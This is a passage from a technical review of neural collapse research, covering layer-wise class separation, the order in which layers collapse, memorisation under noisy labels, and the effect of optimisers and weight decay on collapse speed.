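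Part of the disagreement with He and Su comes from what counts as a layer. In small residual networks, they found that individual layers contributed unequally to separation, while whole blocks, each with a skip connection, contributed about equally. Convolutional networks followed the law only when depth, filter size and number of channels were suitably balanced. He and Su found a less clear pattern in ResNet18 than in shallower residual networks, while Zhou and colleagues, using a different measure, found a nearly constant factor in ResNet18. Whether a type of network appears to follow the law can therefore depend on the measure.

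Separation is also uneven across layers in smaller networks. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, measured separation in fully connected networks with 15 layers. They standardised each neuron's outputs, adjusted for the number of neurons, and then subtracted the average distance between classes from the average distance within classes. The result is 0 for randomly labelled points and −1 for perfectly separated classes.

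They found up to three stages instead of one constant rate. Separation first stayed the same or worsened, for two layers on Fashion-MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. It then improved quickly for about five layers, and finally levelled off or improved more slowly. On MNIST, the quick improvement began immediately. The measure's lower limit of −1 doesn't by itself explain the levelling off, because the quick stage ended at about −0.4 on MNIST and −0.1 on CIFAR-10. But these measurements used test images, for which He and Su also found only an approximate law.

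Schilling and colleagues also trained networks of 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10. All four followed the same curve, so a given layer reached about the same separation however many layers came after it. In He and Su's networks, by contrast, $\rho$ depends on the total depth, and each layer adds less separation when the network has more layers. The two studies used different measures, data and training settings, and it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement.

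### When the equal-factor law holds

The law is best supported in fully connected networks of moderate depth, trained on fairly simple images with batch normalisation and a well-chosen learning rate. Balanced linear layers also follow an equal-factor law when separation is measured by the ratio of traces, and the reason is clear in that case. In large ResNets and Swin Transformers, a constant factor is at best a rough first approximation, and deep ResNets directly contradict it because separation barely changes across their middle layers. The law is therefore better understood as one possible outcome of training than as a property of all trained classifiers. The phase diagram of Shi and colleagues identifies conditions that produce other outcomes.

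He and Su found no equal-factor law in the layers of BERT, an early transformer language model, after fine-tuning it to classify 1,000 sentences as positive or negative. They suggest that each layer of BERT represents individual words or word pieces rather than whole sentences. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He, 2024) instead measured how well each layer's features predict the next token, the word or piece of a word that follows. Prediction improved by about the same factor at every layer in a range of openly available models, including transformers and two alternatives, RWKV and Mamba.

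This regularity is similar, but it concerns how much each layer improves prediction, not how much it contracts the classes. It is also compatible with the successful removal of middle layers from language models. Even if a layer improves prediction as much as its neighbours do, the layers after it can make up for its loss.

### Separation according to wrong labels

All of these measures depend on the labels, so strong separation in a late layer is not always useful. Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained both architectures on the result. At each layer, they divided the within-class spread computed with the correct labels by the spread computed with the noisy labels that the network had learned. They call this the memorisation ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the features group the images more tightly by the noisy labels than by the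 correct ones.

The ratio rose from earlier to later layers in every network. In the ResNets, it exceeded 1 in the last layers and was higher in deeper networks. In the Swin Transformers, it stayed below 1 in all layers and was lower in deeper networks. When Zhou and colleagues added noise to the images instead of corrupting the labels, depth had the opposite effect, with deeper ResNets memorising less and deeper Swin Transformers memorising more.

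They also fitted linear classifiers to the features at different layers and tested them on correctly labelled images. The share of random training labels made little difference to accuracy in the first layers but more in later ones. As that share rose, accuracy declined across more of the final layers. Those layers still improved separation by the training labels, but their features became less useful for recognising the actual classes.

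## Which layers collapse first during training

Layers nearer the output are often said to collapse first. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) proposed this order and called it cascading collapse. In its account, the last layer collapses and then stays nearly fixed, which drives the layer before it to collapse, and so on towards the input. Later measurements support the claim for some meanings of "first" but not for others.

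### Three meanings of "first"

A layer can count as collapsing first if it has the lowest within-class spread at a given moment, if its spread is the first to fall below a threshold, or if its own contribution to separation improves fastest. This contribution is the factor $r_\ell$ by which the layer multiplies the separation fuzziness of its input.

If a later layer has lower fuzziness than an earlier one throughout training, it must reach any fuzziness threshold no later than the earlier one does. Crossing a threshold first is therefore the same finding as having the lowest fuzziness, and both can occur regardless of which layer learned first.

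An earlier layer can't collapse exactly before a later one. Once all examples of a class have identical features at one layer, they have identical features at every later layer, because each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's features. This argument doesn't determine the order of approximate collapse, because a later layer can enlarge small differences within a class relative to the distances between classes.

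Suppose that the fuzziness after layer $\ell$ is $100\rho^\ell$, where $\rho$ is the same for all layers and falls during training. The fuzziness after layer $\ell$ reaches a threshold of 0.1 when $\rho^\ell = 0.001$. This happens for layer 20 when $\rho$ falls to 0.71, for layer 10 at 0.50, and for layer 5 at 0.25. Layer 20 always has the lowest fuzziness and reaches the threshold first, even though every layer multiplies the fuzziness by the same factor. Its fuzziness also falls by the largest percentage, but only because it accumulates the improvements of the 19 layers before it.

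The last layer can cross the threshold first even when it is the last to learn. In the next illustration, three layers learn in order, starting from the input, and each eventually reduces fuzziness tenfold.

| Stage | Fuzziness after layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Layer 1 has learned | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Layer 2 has learned | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 3 has learned | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

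Only layer 3 ever collapses with a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 5, layers 2 and 3 collapse together, before layer 3 has contributed anything.

### The experiment behind the claim

Hui and colleagues based their proposal on a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They trained it on 1,000 MNIST digits for 80,000 steps, using cross-entropy and SGD with momentum. The last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, the middle layer collapsed later and less, and the first layer collapsed least.

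This is a single small experiment, which Hui and colleagues called preliminary. They considered the order and relative speed of collapse across layers still unclear. They also could not tell whether the within-class spread in earlier layers would eventually fall to zero or level off above it. The experiment measured the spread in each layer, so it doesn't establish which layer's own contribution improved first.

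Their measure may also affect the timing. The formula they give compares the features at each step with the class means from the end of training, not the means at that step. If all examples of a class already coincide but their common point moves later, the formula still gives a nonzero spread. It therefore shows when features settle into their final positions, which can be well after each class has contracted.

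### Earlier layers can improve first

He and Su tracked an eight-layer network for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10 and found that earlier layers reached their final share of separation sooner than later ones. They describe the later layers as catching up once the earlier ones have learned the necessary features. If "first" means reaching that final share soonest, the order is the reverse of the common claim that later layers collapse first.

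They also found that fuzziness can rise from layer to layer at initialisation. A later layer may therefore start out less collapsed than an earlier one, and the earlier layer could cross a loose threshold for collapse first, before the usual ordering appears.

In their 20-layer network, the common factor kept falling after the layers' contributions had evened out at about epoch 100. From then on, the network behaved much like the illustration with a common $\rho$. Later layers would reach a strict threshold first, although the layers were improving their own contributions at about the same rate. The learning rate dropped tenfold at epochs 200 and 400, which may have affected when the last layer's fuzziness settled.

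The order also depends on nonlinearity and noise. In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, a revised version of their earlier paper, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025) tracked the layers of a ReLU network with seven hidden layers as it trained on MNIST. The layers ended up in the same patterns as in their phase diagram, with later layers ahead when nonlinearity outweighed noise and earlier layers ahead when noise was stronger. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the weights of later layers also changed faster.

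In one of their experiments, the same network produced both of these outcomes, as well as an even division across layers. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST until it converged at about epoch 4,000, when later layers contributed most to class separation. They then added 5 per cent dropout, and the contributions became even. At epoch 8,000 they raised dropout to 30 per cent, and the earlier layers became the largest contributors. Test accuracy improved after the first change and fell after the second. Each layer's share of the separation can therefore change long after a network has fitted its labels, so which layers appear to collapse first may depend on when one measures them.

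The mechanical analogy doesn't fully explain why earlier layers collapsed ahead of later ones in He and Su's networks. In a chain without noise, the pull acts on the last block first, so the springs start stretching at the output end and the stretching spreads towards the input. Under strong noise with uneven friction, all the blocks could move forward at once, and the spring at the fixed end would stretch early. It is unknown whether He and Su's networks were noisy enough for this.

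### Curves for individual layers

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, measured every layer of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks at epochs 10, 100 and 350. They counted a layer as collapsed when within-class spread made up less than about 20 per cent of the total variance of its features. This corresponds to a ratio of traces of 0.25, 25 times the 0.01 cut-off that Rupa uses for deeper networks. In each network, all layers past a certain depth stayed below the 20 per cent cut-off.

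As training progressed, the class means in the collapsed layers approached a simplex ETF, most clearly in the layers closest to the output. In earlier collapsed layers, the class means could remain irregularly arranged, especially in convolutional networks. A layer can therefore meet a loose version of NC1 well before it meets NC2, and it may never meet NC2. But three snapshots are too few to show the order in which the layers collapsed, because layers that collapsed at epochs 11 and 99 would both first be measured as collapsed at epoch 100.

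The order might also differ between NC1 and NC2. Parker and colleagues found that almost all of the reduction in within-class spread occurred in the earlier layers of their trained networks. NC1 then stayed roughly level through the later layers, while the angles between class means continued to improve. On such a plateau, tiny differences would determine which layer crosses an NC1 threshold first, so the order would mean little. The angles still distinguish the later layers. These findings concern networks at the end of training, and CIFAR100 was an exception.

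In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti and Galanti (2022) tracked every layer over 500 epochs. They defined a network's effective depth as the earliest layer at which every training example is closer to the mean of its own class than to any other class mean. This condition is weaker than NC1, because classes that are far enough apart can meet it even if each still has considerable spread.

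In convolutional networks with eight or more hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the eighth and all later layers assigned nearly 100 per cent of the training images to the correct class mean, however many layers the network had. A network with only three hidden layers fitted the training images without collapsing.

Wrong labels increased the effective depth of a ten-layer network trained on MNIST. With correct labels, each of the last five layers exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on the training labels. When Galanti and Galanti replaced 5 per cent of the labels with random ones, only the tenth layer did. The effective depth, defined here as the first layer above 99 per cent, thus rose from 6 to 10, although the network still fitted all its labels. Labels that are harder to fit evidently need more layers before the classes separate.

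### A tunnel that forms within the first epoch

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found a similar two-part division. They trained a linear classifier on the features from each layer of a trained network and measured each classifier's accuracy. Accuracy nearly reached that of the full network by the end of the earlier layers, which they call the extractor. The remaining layers, the tunnel, added little accuracy but compressed the features. In a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at about the seventh layer.

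Within the first 75 training steps, the numerical rank of the features in the later layers of VGG19 fell to roughly the number of classes. At 128 images per step, this is 9,600 images, less than a fifth of one epoch. Low rank alone does not count as collapse, so this drop does not show that the later layers had collapsed by then.

But low rank is a weaker property than NC1. Features can occupy only ten dimensions and still vary widely within each class along those dimensions. The measure also counts only singular values of the feature covariance that exceed a thousandth of the largest. If the variance along one direction grows quickly, the measured rank can fall even though the variance along the other directions has not shrunk.

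Masarczyk and colleagues found a similar pattern in the weights. When they compared checkpoints ten epochs apart, the tunnel layers' weights stabilised early, while the extractor layers' weights changed much more. The small changes in the tunnel still mattered, because resetting its weights to their initial values badly damaged accuracy. These results are consistent with He and Su's finding that the contributions of earlier layers settle first. The factor by which a layer separates classes can change even when its weights are nearly constant, because the features entering it are changing.

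Depth had little effect on where the tunnel began. In fully connected networks of different depths, it always began at the fourth layer, and extra layers only made it longer. With more classes, the tunnel began closer to the output. In a ResNet34, for example, it began at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100, if its start is defined as the layer where linear classifiers reach 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy.

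Both groups found the boundary between collapsed and uncollapsed layers at a roughly fixed distance from the input. If collapse spread backwards from the output by a fixed number of layers during training, the boundary would instead lie at a fixed distance from the output. Collapse could still spread backwards until it reaches layers that cannot separate the classes any further, which would leave the same boundary at the end of training.

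Even when collapse increases with depth overall, a later layer can be less collapsed than an earlier one. In a 20-layer network, Shi and colleagues found that separation stalled and even worsened from the 14th to the 18th layer. When they replaced the layers after the 13th with a newly trained linear classifier, the network reached 89.6 per cent test accuracy. In Masarczyk and colleagues' ResNet34, the features' rank rose sharply at layer 29, near the end of a residual stage.

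### A class can contract and then expand

Spread does not always keep falling during training, so the first crossing of a threshold may not mark a lasting collapse. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons to sort 8,192 MNIST digits into two groups. They rescaled each feature vector to length 1, then tracked the radius of each class and the distance between the two class centres.

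For about 12 to 15 epochs, the classes shrank and moved apart. They then slowly expanded and drifted back towards each other, though they remained tighter and farther apart than at the start. At the turning point, the network still misclassified about 800 examples, which Ciceri and colleagues call stragglers. The network could classify these correctly only by making the rest less compact. When the researchers removed the stragglers and retrained the network, the classes contracted without any reversal. Removing the same number of randomly chosen examples made little difference.

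The same reversal appeared on two other simple image datasets and in an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. It disappeared when the labels were assigned at random.

A reversal can change the apparent order of the layers. Suppose layer A falls below a threshold at epoch 10, rises above it at epoch 20 and falls below it permanently at epoch 80, while layer B falls below it once, at epoch 50. Layer A collapses first if we date collapse by the first crossing, but second if we use the last. The last crossing fits neural collapse better, because collapse is a state that training approaches and keeps. Ciceri and colleagues studied tasks with two classes, so it remains open how often such reversals occur in deep networks with many classes.

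### How later layers could make earlier ones collapse

Hui and colleagues suggested that collapse spreads backward from the output, and this mechanism works, at least in part, in linear layers with weight decay. Under squared error, a network that fits its labels gives all examples of a class nearly the same scores. The later weights then map any remaining within-class differences to zero, so the earlier weights receive no gradient to preserve those differences, and weight decay removes them.

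The argument is the same as Wu and Mondelli's for their three-layer network. Where training stops, the gradient and weight decay cancel in each linear layer, so the layer's output has no component that the next linear matrix $W_\ell$ maps to zero. $W_\ell$ therefore maps different feature vectors from that layer to different outputs, so if all examples of a class coincide after $W_\ell$, they already coincided before it. Repeating this step extends the result back to the output of the first linear layer.

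The starting point is weaker under cross-entropy, because a network can fit the labels closely without giving every example of a class the same scores.

A ReLU between the layers can also stop the process. Suppose $W_\ell$ adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons, and two examples of the same class produce the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both sum to 2, so the class has collapsed after $W_\ell$ but not before it. If the two examples' inputs are more than 90 degrees apart, the gradient and weight decay can cancel exactly there, because each neuron's gradient comes only from the example that activates it. An earlier ReLU layer can therefore keep some within-class spread indefinitely. This is one possible answer to the question that Hui and colleagues left open.

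If the features after $W_\ell$ have already collapsed, weight decay also limits the rank of $W_\ell$, even in a ReLU network. The error backpropagated to $W_\ell$ is then the same for all examples of a class, so the loss gradient is a sum of $K$ terms, each the product of one class's error and the mean of that class's input features. When training converges, weight decay balances this gradient, so $W_\ell$ has rank at most $K$ and responds only to directions in the span of the class means.

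The weights that Rangamani and colleagues measured largely fit this prediction. In the collapsed layers of their fully connected and residual networks, the $K$ largest singular values were nearly equal and much larger than the rest. The weights' input directions also aligned much more closely with the class means than at initialisation. The pattern was weaker in convolutional networks. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* reports low-dimensional features below the last layer of models that predict numerical values, so this kind of compression does not require separate classes.

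A related explanation concerns how strongly each direction affects the scores. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of gradients of the scores for example $i$ with respect to the features that enter a layer. The average gradient outer product is

$$G = \frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top J_i .$$

Directions that have no effect on the scores contribute nothing to $G$. One hypothesis is that $W^\top W$ becomes roughly proportional to $G$, or to a power of it, when a network learns features from small starting weights. For example, if the scores are ten times as sensitive to one direction as to another, $G$ has entries of 100 and 1 for them. A matrix with $W^\top W = G$ amplifies the first direction ten times as much as the second, so the variance in the second falls a hundredfold relative to the first. When the second direction contains mostly within-class differences, this scaling contributes directly to NC1.

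In this mechanism, earlier and later layers affect each other. $G$ depends on the later layers, so gradients from the output carry back information about which directions matter. The resulting reduction in spread then gives every later layer tighter classes as input.

### Simultaneous decay can look like a cascade

None of the theorems on deep networks discussed here establishes when each layer collapses. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers only the layer before the classifier. In a linear head, the imbalance decays at the same rate for every pair of neighbouring layers, so that law does not imply that the last pair balances first.

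A simplified linear head nevertheless produces an apparent cascade. Suppose the head already fits its labels, the layers before it no longer change, and each weight matrix has two separate parts. The first part carries the class means, and the second carries only within-class differences, which never reach the scores. Under gradient flow, the second part receives no gradient from the loss, so weight decay shrinks it like $e^{-\lambda t}$ in every matrix.

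Within-class differences at the $\ell$-th layer of the head have passed through $\ell$ of these shrinking matrices. Their variance therefore falls like

$$e^{-2\ell\lambda t},$$

and a tenfold reduction takes $\ln 10/(2\ell\lambda)$ units of time. The table uses $\lambda = 0.001$.

| Layer of the linear head | Time for a tenfold fall in within-class variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,151 |
| 2 | 576 |
| 3 | 384 |
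| 4 | 288 |

The fourth layer's features collapse four times as fast as the first layer's, although the relevant weights shrink at the same rate in all four layers. Each layer starts to collapse before the later ones have finished. A plot of NC1 against time would still look like collapse spreading from the output towards the input, much like the curves Hui and colleagues reported. Those curves alone are therefore not evidence that collapse in one layer triggers collapse in the layer before it.

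*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* proves, for squared error, that within-class variability decreases with depth. This result compares the spread in each layer and doesn't determine when the layers' own contributions improve. The paper also describes an attempt to train a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 one layer at a time, in repeated rounds, which was much harder than training all the layers together. Longer rounds helped when there were only one or two hidden layers, but in the ten-layer network, rounds of more than three epochs led to a higher loss and weaker collapse in the later layers, plausibly because the best weights for one layer depend on the weights of the others.

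An experiment by Rangamani and colleagues could be extended to test the backward mechanism more directly. They fixed the last few layers of a ten-layer network as simplex ETFs and trained only the layers before them, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy, but accuracy fell when they also fixed layers that had not collapsed in ordinary training. They did not report how quickly the remaining layers collapsed. If collapse in the later layers causes the earlier ones to collapse, the earlier layers should collapse sooner when the later layers are fixed this way than when every layer starts from random weights.

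## What sets the speed of collapse

How soon a layer collapses depends on the training settings and the layer's position in the network. In the theory, the loss quickly separates the class means, while weight decay slowly removes whatever has no effect on the scores, over a time proportional to $1/\lambda$. The optimiser determines how strongly weight decay acts and, in some cases, whether it can complete the collapse.

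### A sum that cross-entropy cannot change

Zhao and colleagues studied a new measure, NC0, because the original measures are hard to follow through training mathematically. Let $w_k$ be the classifier's row for class $k$ and $d$ the number of features. Then

$$m = \sum_k w_k, \qquad \mathrm{NC0} = \frac{\|m\|}{d}.$$

In a fully collapsed network, the rows of $W$ line up with the centred class means, which sum to zero, so $m$ must be negligible relative to $W$. A negligible $m$ does not imply collapse, because the rows of many classifiers that have not collapsed also sum to zero.

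For an example with features $h$, predicted probabilities $q_k$ and one-hot label $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to row $k$ is $(q_k-y_k)h$. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the entries of the label, which gives

$$\sum_k (q_k-y_k)\,h = (1-1)\,h = 0 .$$

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes, and the first class is correct. A gradient step then adds $0.3\eta h$ to the first row and subtracts $0.2\eta h$ and $0.1\eta h$ from the other two. These changes add to zero, so the sum of the rows stays the same. This holds for every example, and therefore for every batch, whatever network produces the features.

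Under SGD, only weight decay can therefore shrink $m$. Without momentum, each step multiplies $m$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, shrinking $m$ by a factor of $e\approx2.7$ takes about 20,000 steps.

Momentum makes the optimiser follow a running sum of past gradients, in which the weight of each gradient shrinks by a factor $\beta$ at every step. Coupled weight decay is part of the gradient, so it enters this sum too, and each contribution eventually counts $1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots = 1/(1-\beta)$ times. With $\beta=0.9$ the decay is ten times as fast, and the same reduction takes about 2,000 steps. More exactly, the factor per step is the larger root of

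$$r^2-(1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\,r+\beta=0,$$

which is close to $1-\eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$ when $\eta\lambda$ is small.

Decoupled weight decay is not added to the running sum, so $m$ still takes 20,000 steps. The running sum amplifies the loss gradients tenfold in both cases, so SGD with decoupled decay behaves roughly like SGD with coupled decay of strength $\lambda(1-\beta)$, which is ten times weaker here. Under SGD, $m$ therefore vanishes with either form of decay, but more slowly when the decay is decoupled.

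### Six optimisers compared

Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9 and VGG9 image classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. They used SGD, Adam and Signum, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction of its momentum's sign. They ran each optimiser with coupled and with decoupled weight decay, and a final W in the name marks the decoupled version. For each combination of network, dataset and optimiser version, they tried three learning rates, six momentum values and six weight decay values, for a total of 3,888 runs. Each run lasted 200 epochs, and the learning rate fell tenfold after one third of the epochs and again after two thirds. They kept the roughly 2,500 runs that reached 99 per cent training accuracy.

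The table gives the final measures for a ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST, trained with settings that follow the 2020 measurements.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | coupled | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
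| SignumW | decoupled | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

Coupled weight decay gave lower values than decoupled decay on every measure for all three optimisers. SGDW's values were almost as high as AdamW's, even though its NC0 provably goes to zero, so we can't tell from a single setting whether a network is collapsing slowly or will never collapse.

The formula for $m$ shows that SGDW was merely slow. An epoch of 60,000 images in batches of 128 has 469 steps, and because the learning rate is cut twice, the last 133 epochs contribute little. With the learning rate of 0.0679 and weight decay of 0.0005 from the 2020 measurements, the exponents $\eta\lambda$ add up to about 1.18 over the run, so $m$ should end at $e^{-1.18}$, or 31 per cent, of its initial length. The measured NC0 of SGDW fell by 68.9 per cent, to 31.1 per cent of its initial value. For SGD, with coupled decay and momentum of 0.9,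 the exponent is ten times larger, so practically nothing should remain, and the measured remainder was less than 0.5 per cent.

Stronger decay removed the shortfall for SGDW. The SGDW run with the lowest NC3 on this task used a weight decay of 0.05 and ended with NC1 at 0.01, NC2 at 0.15 and NC3 at 0.10, slightly better than the best run with coupled SGD. The best AdamW run, the partly collapsed network with an NC3 of 0.49, used a weight decay of 5, and its NC0 rose to 8.09. From all the runs, Zhao and colleagues concluded that adaptive optimisers need coupled weight decay to reach full collapse.

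### Why adaptive optimisers need the coupling

Their theoretical argument uses sign gradient descent, a special case of Adam without averaging over past steps. It moves every weight up or down by exactly $\eta$, regardless of the gradient's size. To keep the calculation tractable, they fixed the features in a simplex ETF and trained only the classifier.

With ten classes, each column of $W$ then has one weight with loss gradient $-9\psi$ and nine weights with gradient $\psi$, for some positive $\psi$. These gradients sum to zero, but each step uses only their signs, so it raises the first weight by $\eta$ and lowers each of the other nine by $\eta$. The sum of the column therefore falls by $8\eta$ per step.

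With decoupled decay, this continues until the shrinkage balances the fixed steps, at which point the one weight is $1/\lambda$ and the other nine are $-1/\lambda$. The column then sums to $-8/\lambda$. Stronger decay brings this sum closer to zero but shrinks all of $W$ in proportion, so the length of $m$ relative to the size of $W$ stays at 80 per cent of its largest possible value. With only two classes, the two weights cancel and the problem disappears.

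With coupled decay, the optimiser adds $\lambda W$ to the gradient before it takes the sign. A weight stops drifting once this total is zero, so the large weight settles near $9\psi/\lambda$ and the others near $-\psi/\lambda$, and the column sums to zero. NC0 first rises, as with decoupled decay, and then falls again. It vanishes completely if the learning rate also goes to zero in a suitable way, since fixed steps would otherwise keep each weight jumping back and forth around its final value. (A summary table in the paper lists the outcomes for the two kinds of decay the other way round, but the theorems, their proofs and the main text all agree with the account here.)

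Adam divides by a running average of gradient sizes, which is gentler than taking signs, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly, but experiments provide some of the missing evidence. In a UFM with ten classes and 10,000 examples, NC0 and NC3 ended at least ten times higher with AdamW than with Adam. Zhao and colleagues also trained a ResNet9 on MNIST with both coupled and decoupled weight decay, keeping their total at 0.0005. As they shifted more of the total from decoupled to coupled, NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. This is the best evidence that the coupling itself matters, because only the split between the two kinds of decay differed between runs.

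### What AdamW fails to collapse

Adding the same vector to every row of the classifier changes all the scores for an example by the same amount, which does not affect the softmax output. A large $m$ therefore does not affect the predictions or the loss, and it does not stop the features from collapsing. This explains how AdamW can reach very low NC1 and NC2 while failing NC0.

It may explain much of the NC3 failure too. NC3 compares $W$ with the centred class means, and the part that all rows share is perpendicular to these. If this shared part makes up a fraction $s$ of the squared size of $W$, and everything else is perfectly aligned, the NC3 distance is

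$$\sqrt{2-2\sqrt{1-s}} .$$

The best AdamW run's NC3 distance of 0.49 requires only $s\approx0.23$. SignumW's distance of 1.40 is close to $\sqrt2$, the value for a classifier that consists almost entirely of the shared part. Subtracting the average row from $W$ before computing NC3 would show whether anything else contributes to the misalignment. Across 399 runs of the ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST, NC0 accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in NC3 but was visibly less related to NC1 and NC2.

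Longer training did little to fix the failure to align. When Zhao and colleagues extended AdamW runs from 200 to 2,000 epochs, NC1 and NC2 improved for some values of weight decay, but NC0 and NC3 barely moved. A ResNet50 on ImageNet showed the same gap between Adam and AdamW. Results for small vision transformers on CIFAR10 were less clear. With stronger decay, NC0 first rose and then fell under both optimisers, while NC3 first fell and then rose.

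So the evidence is strong that AdamW keeps ordinary image classifiers from full collapse under cross-entropy, but much weaker that it keeps their features from collapsing. The argument also doesn't apply to squared error, where the errors in an example's scores need not sum to zero, so the loss itself changes $m$. Without a bias, the best classifier under squared error has perpendicular rows, which don't sum to zero.

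### Training without weight decay

When $\lambda=0$, SGD leaves $m$ at its initial value. This is compatible with the proof by Ji and colleagues that gradient flow on cross-entropy collapses without weight decay, because collapse requires $m$ to vanish only relative to $W$, and $W$ grows without limit.

But the squared size of the weights grows only like $\log t$, so halving the relative size of $m$ requires raising the training time to the fourth power, for example from a thousand steps to a trillion.

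The experiments are consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST with SGD and no weight decay, and it classified every training image correctly within 40 epochs. After 2,000 epochs, the lowest values were about 0.2 for NC1, 0.55 for NC2 and 0.7 for NC3. With weight decay, the best run reached 0.02, 0.2 and 0.13 in 200 epochs. They therefore claim only that weight decay is essential in training runs of practical length, and that claim is well supported.

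They also tested NC0 divided by the size of $W$, the quantity on which the argument for collapse depends. With weight decay, the rescaling made little difference. Without weight decay, the rescaled NC0 did not track the other measures. Momentum had a consistent effect on it, yet NC1, NC2 and NC3 were lower with less momentum. A falling NC0 is therefore a poor sign of progress toward collapse when there is no weight decay.

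*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* reports that networks that predict numerical values instead of classes also need weight decay to collapse below the last layer.

### Momentum as a larger learning rate

Zhao and colleagues compared two SGD runs with a weight decay of 0.005 that differed only in momentum, 0.7 against 0.9. Both ended with nearly identical training loss, but their collapse measures differed considerably. Across a wider range of values, collapse was consistently stronger with more momentum. They concluded that momentum promotes collapse beyond its effect on the convergence of the loss.

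A simpler explanation is that, with coupled decay, momentum acts much like a learning rate of $\eta/(1-\beta)$, which is three times higher at 0.9 than at 0.7. The slow decay then progresses three times as far in the same number of steps. Equal losses don't rule this out, because the loss settles long before the decay has finished. A run with momentum of 0.7 and a tripled learning rate would show whether momentum has any further effect.

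### Collapse times for different settings

Rupa measured how long fully connected ReLU networks took to collapse on MNIST, with collapse defined as an NC1 below 0.01. The standard network had five hidden layers of 512 neurons and a weight decay of 0.0001, and the optimiser was Adam with coupled decay. Rupa ran each setting three times. All runs began with 200 epochs of cross-entropy and then switched to squared error, because NC1 stalled under cross-entropy alone. The epoch totals for these networks include those first 200 epochs, but the last column of the table leaves them out.

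| Setting varied | Value | Average epoch of collapse | Epochs after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.00001 | 380 | 180 |
| | 0.00005 | 290 | 90 |
| | 0.0001 | 297 | 97 |
| | 0.0005 | none | none |
| Width | 128 | 383 | 183 |
| | 256 | 327 | 127 |
| | 512 | 310 | 110 |
| | 1,024 | 257 | 57 |
| Hidden layers | 5 | 297 | 97 |
| | 7 | 340 | 140 |

Rupa trained the standard network in three separate experiments, and its average collapse time was 297, 310 and 287 epochs. Differences of ten or twenty epochs are therefore noise, including the one between the two middle values of weight decay.

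Width has the clearest effect. The total time falls by a third as width increases from 128 to 1,024 neurons, while the time after the switch falls by more than two thirds. Rupa suggests that wider networks give the features more ways to shrink, but this is still a guess.

Weight decay affects the speed of collapse less than the theory for gradient descent suggests. A tenfold increase in $\lambda$ cut the time after the switch from 180 to 97 epochs, whereas a time proportional to $1/\lambda$ would have fallen to 18. Adam may be the reason, because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. When a weight receives no gradient from the loss, only the coupled decay term is left, and after this division the weight shrinks at a speed that hardly depends on $\lambda$. In practice the loss gradients are noisy and never exactly zero, so the effect of $\lambda$ on the speed probably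 lies between proportional and negligible.

No run collapsed at a weight decay of 0.0005, which Rupa describes as a sharp upper limit. But NC1 in those runs levelled off at about 0.03, which would have counted as collapse under the looser cut-off of 0.05 that Rupa applied to shallow networks. The limit also doesn't hold in general, since the Adam run with the lowest NC3 in Zhao and colleagues' experiments used a coupled decay a hundred times larger, on a different architecture and with cross-entropy throughout.

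The looser cut-off matters even more when comparing depths. Networks with two and three hidden layers collapsed at epochs 273 and 250 on average, so Rupa concluded that three layers is the fastest depth. Those averages use the cut-off of 0.05, so they aren't comparable with the results for five and seven layers. The 23-epoch gap between two and three layers is also smaller than the standard deviations across runs, which were 67 and 35 epochs. The only comparison the results support is that seven layers took longer than five, and it rests on three runs at each depth.

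### A residual network that collapsed too early

Rupa also reports that a ResNet-20 collapsed on MNIST at epoch 110 in all three runs, six times sooner than on CIFAR10. Under the stated protocol, epoch 110 falls in the cross-entropy phase, 90 epochs before the switch that was supposed to make collapse possible. Either the network collapsed under cross-entropy alone, or the epochs were counted from the switch, or the first phase was shorter than stated. The paper does not include enough detail to tell which.

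The length of the network's features favours the first explanation. At collapse they had an average length of 5.9, compared with 1.5 on CIFAR10 and 1.7 on Fashion-MNIST for the same architecture. Features are long under cross-entropy and shrink under squared error, so one might expect features this long before the switch. In that case the figure is weak evidence about the effect of the dataset, because the loss differed as well.

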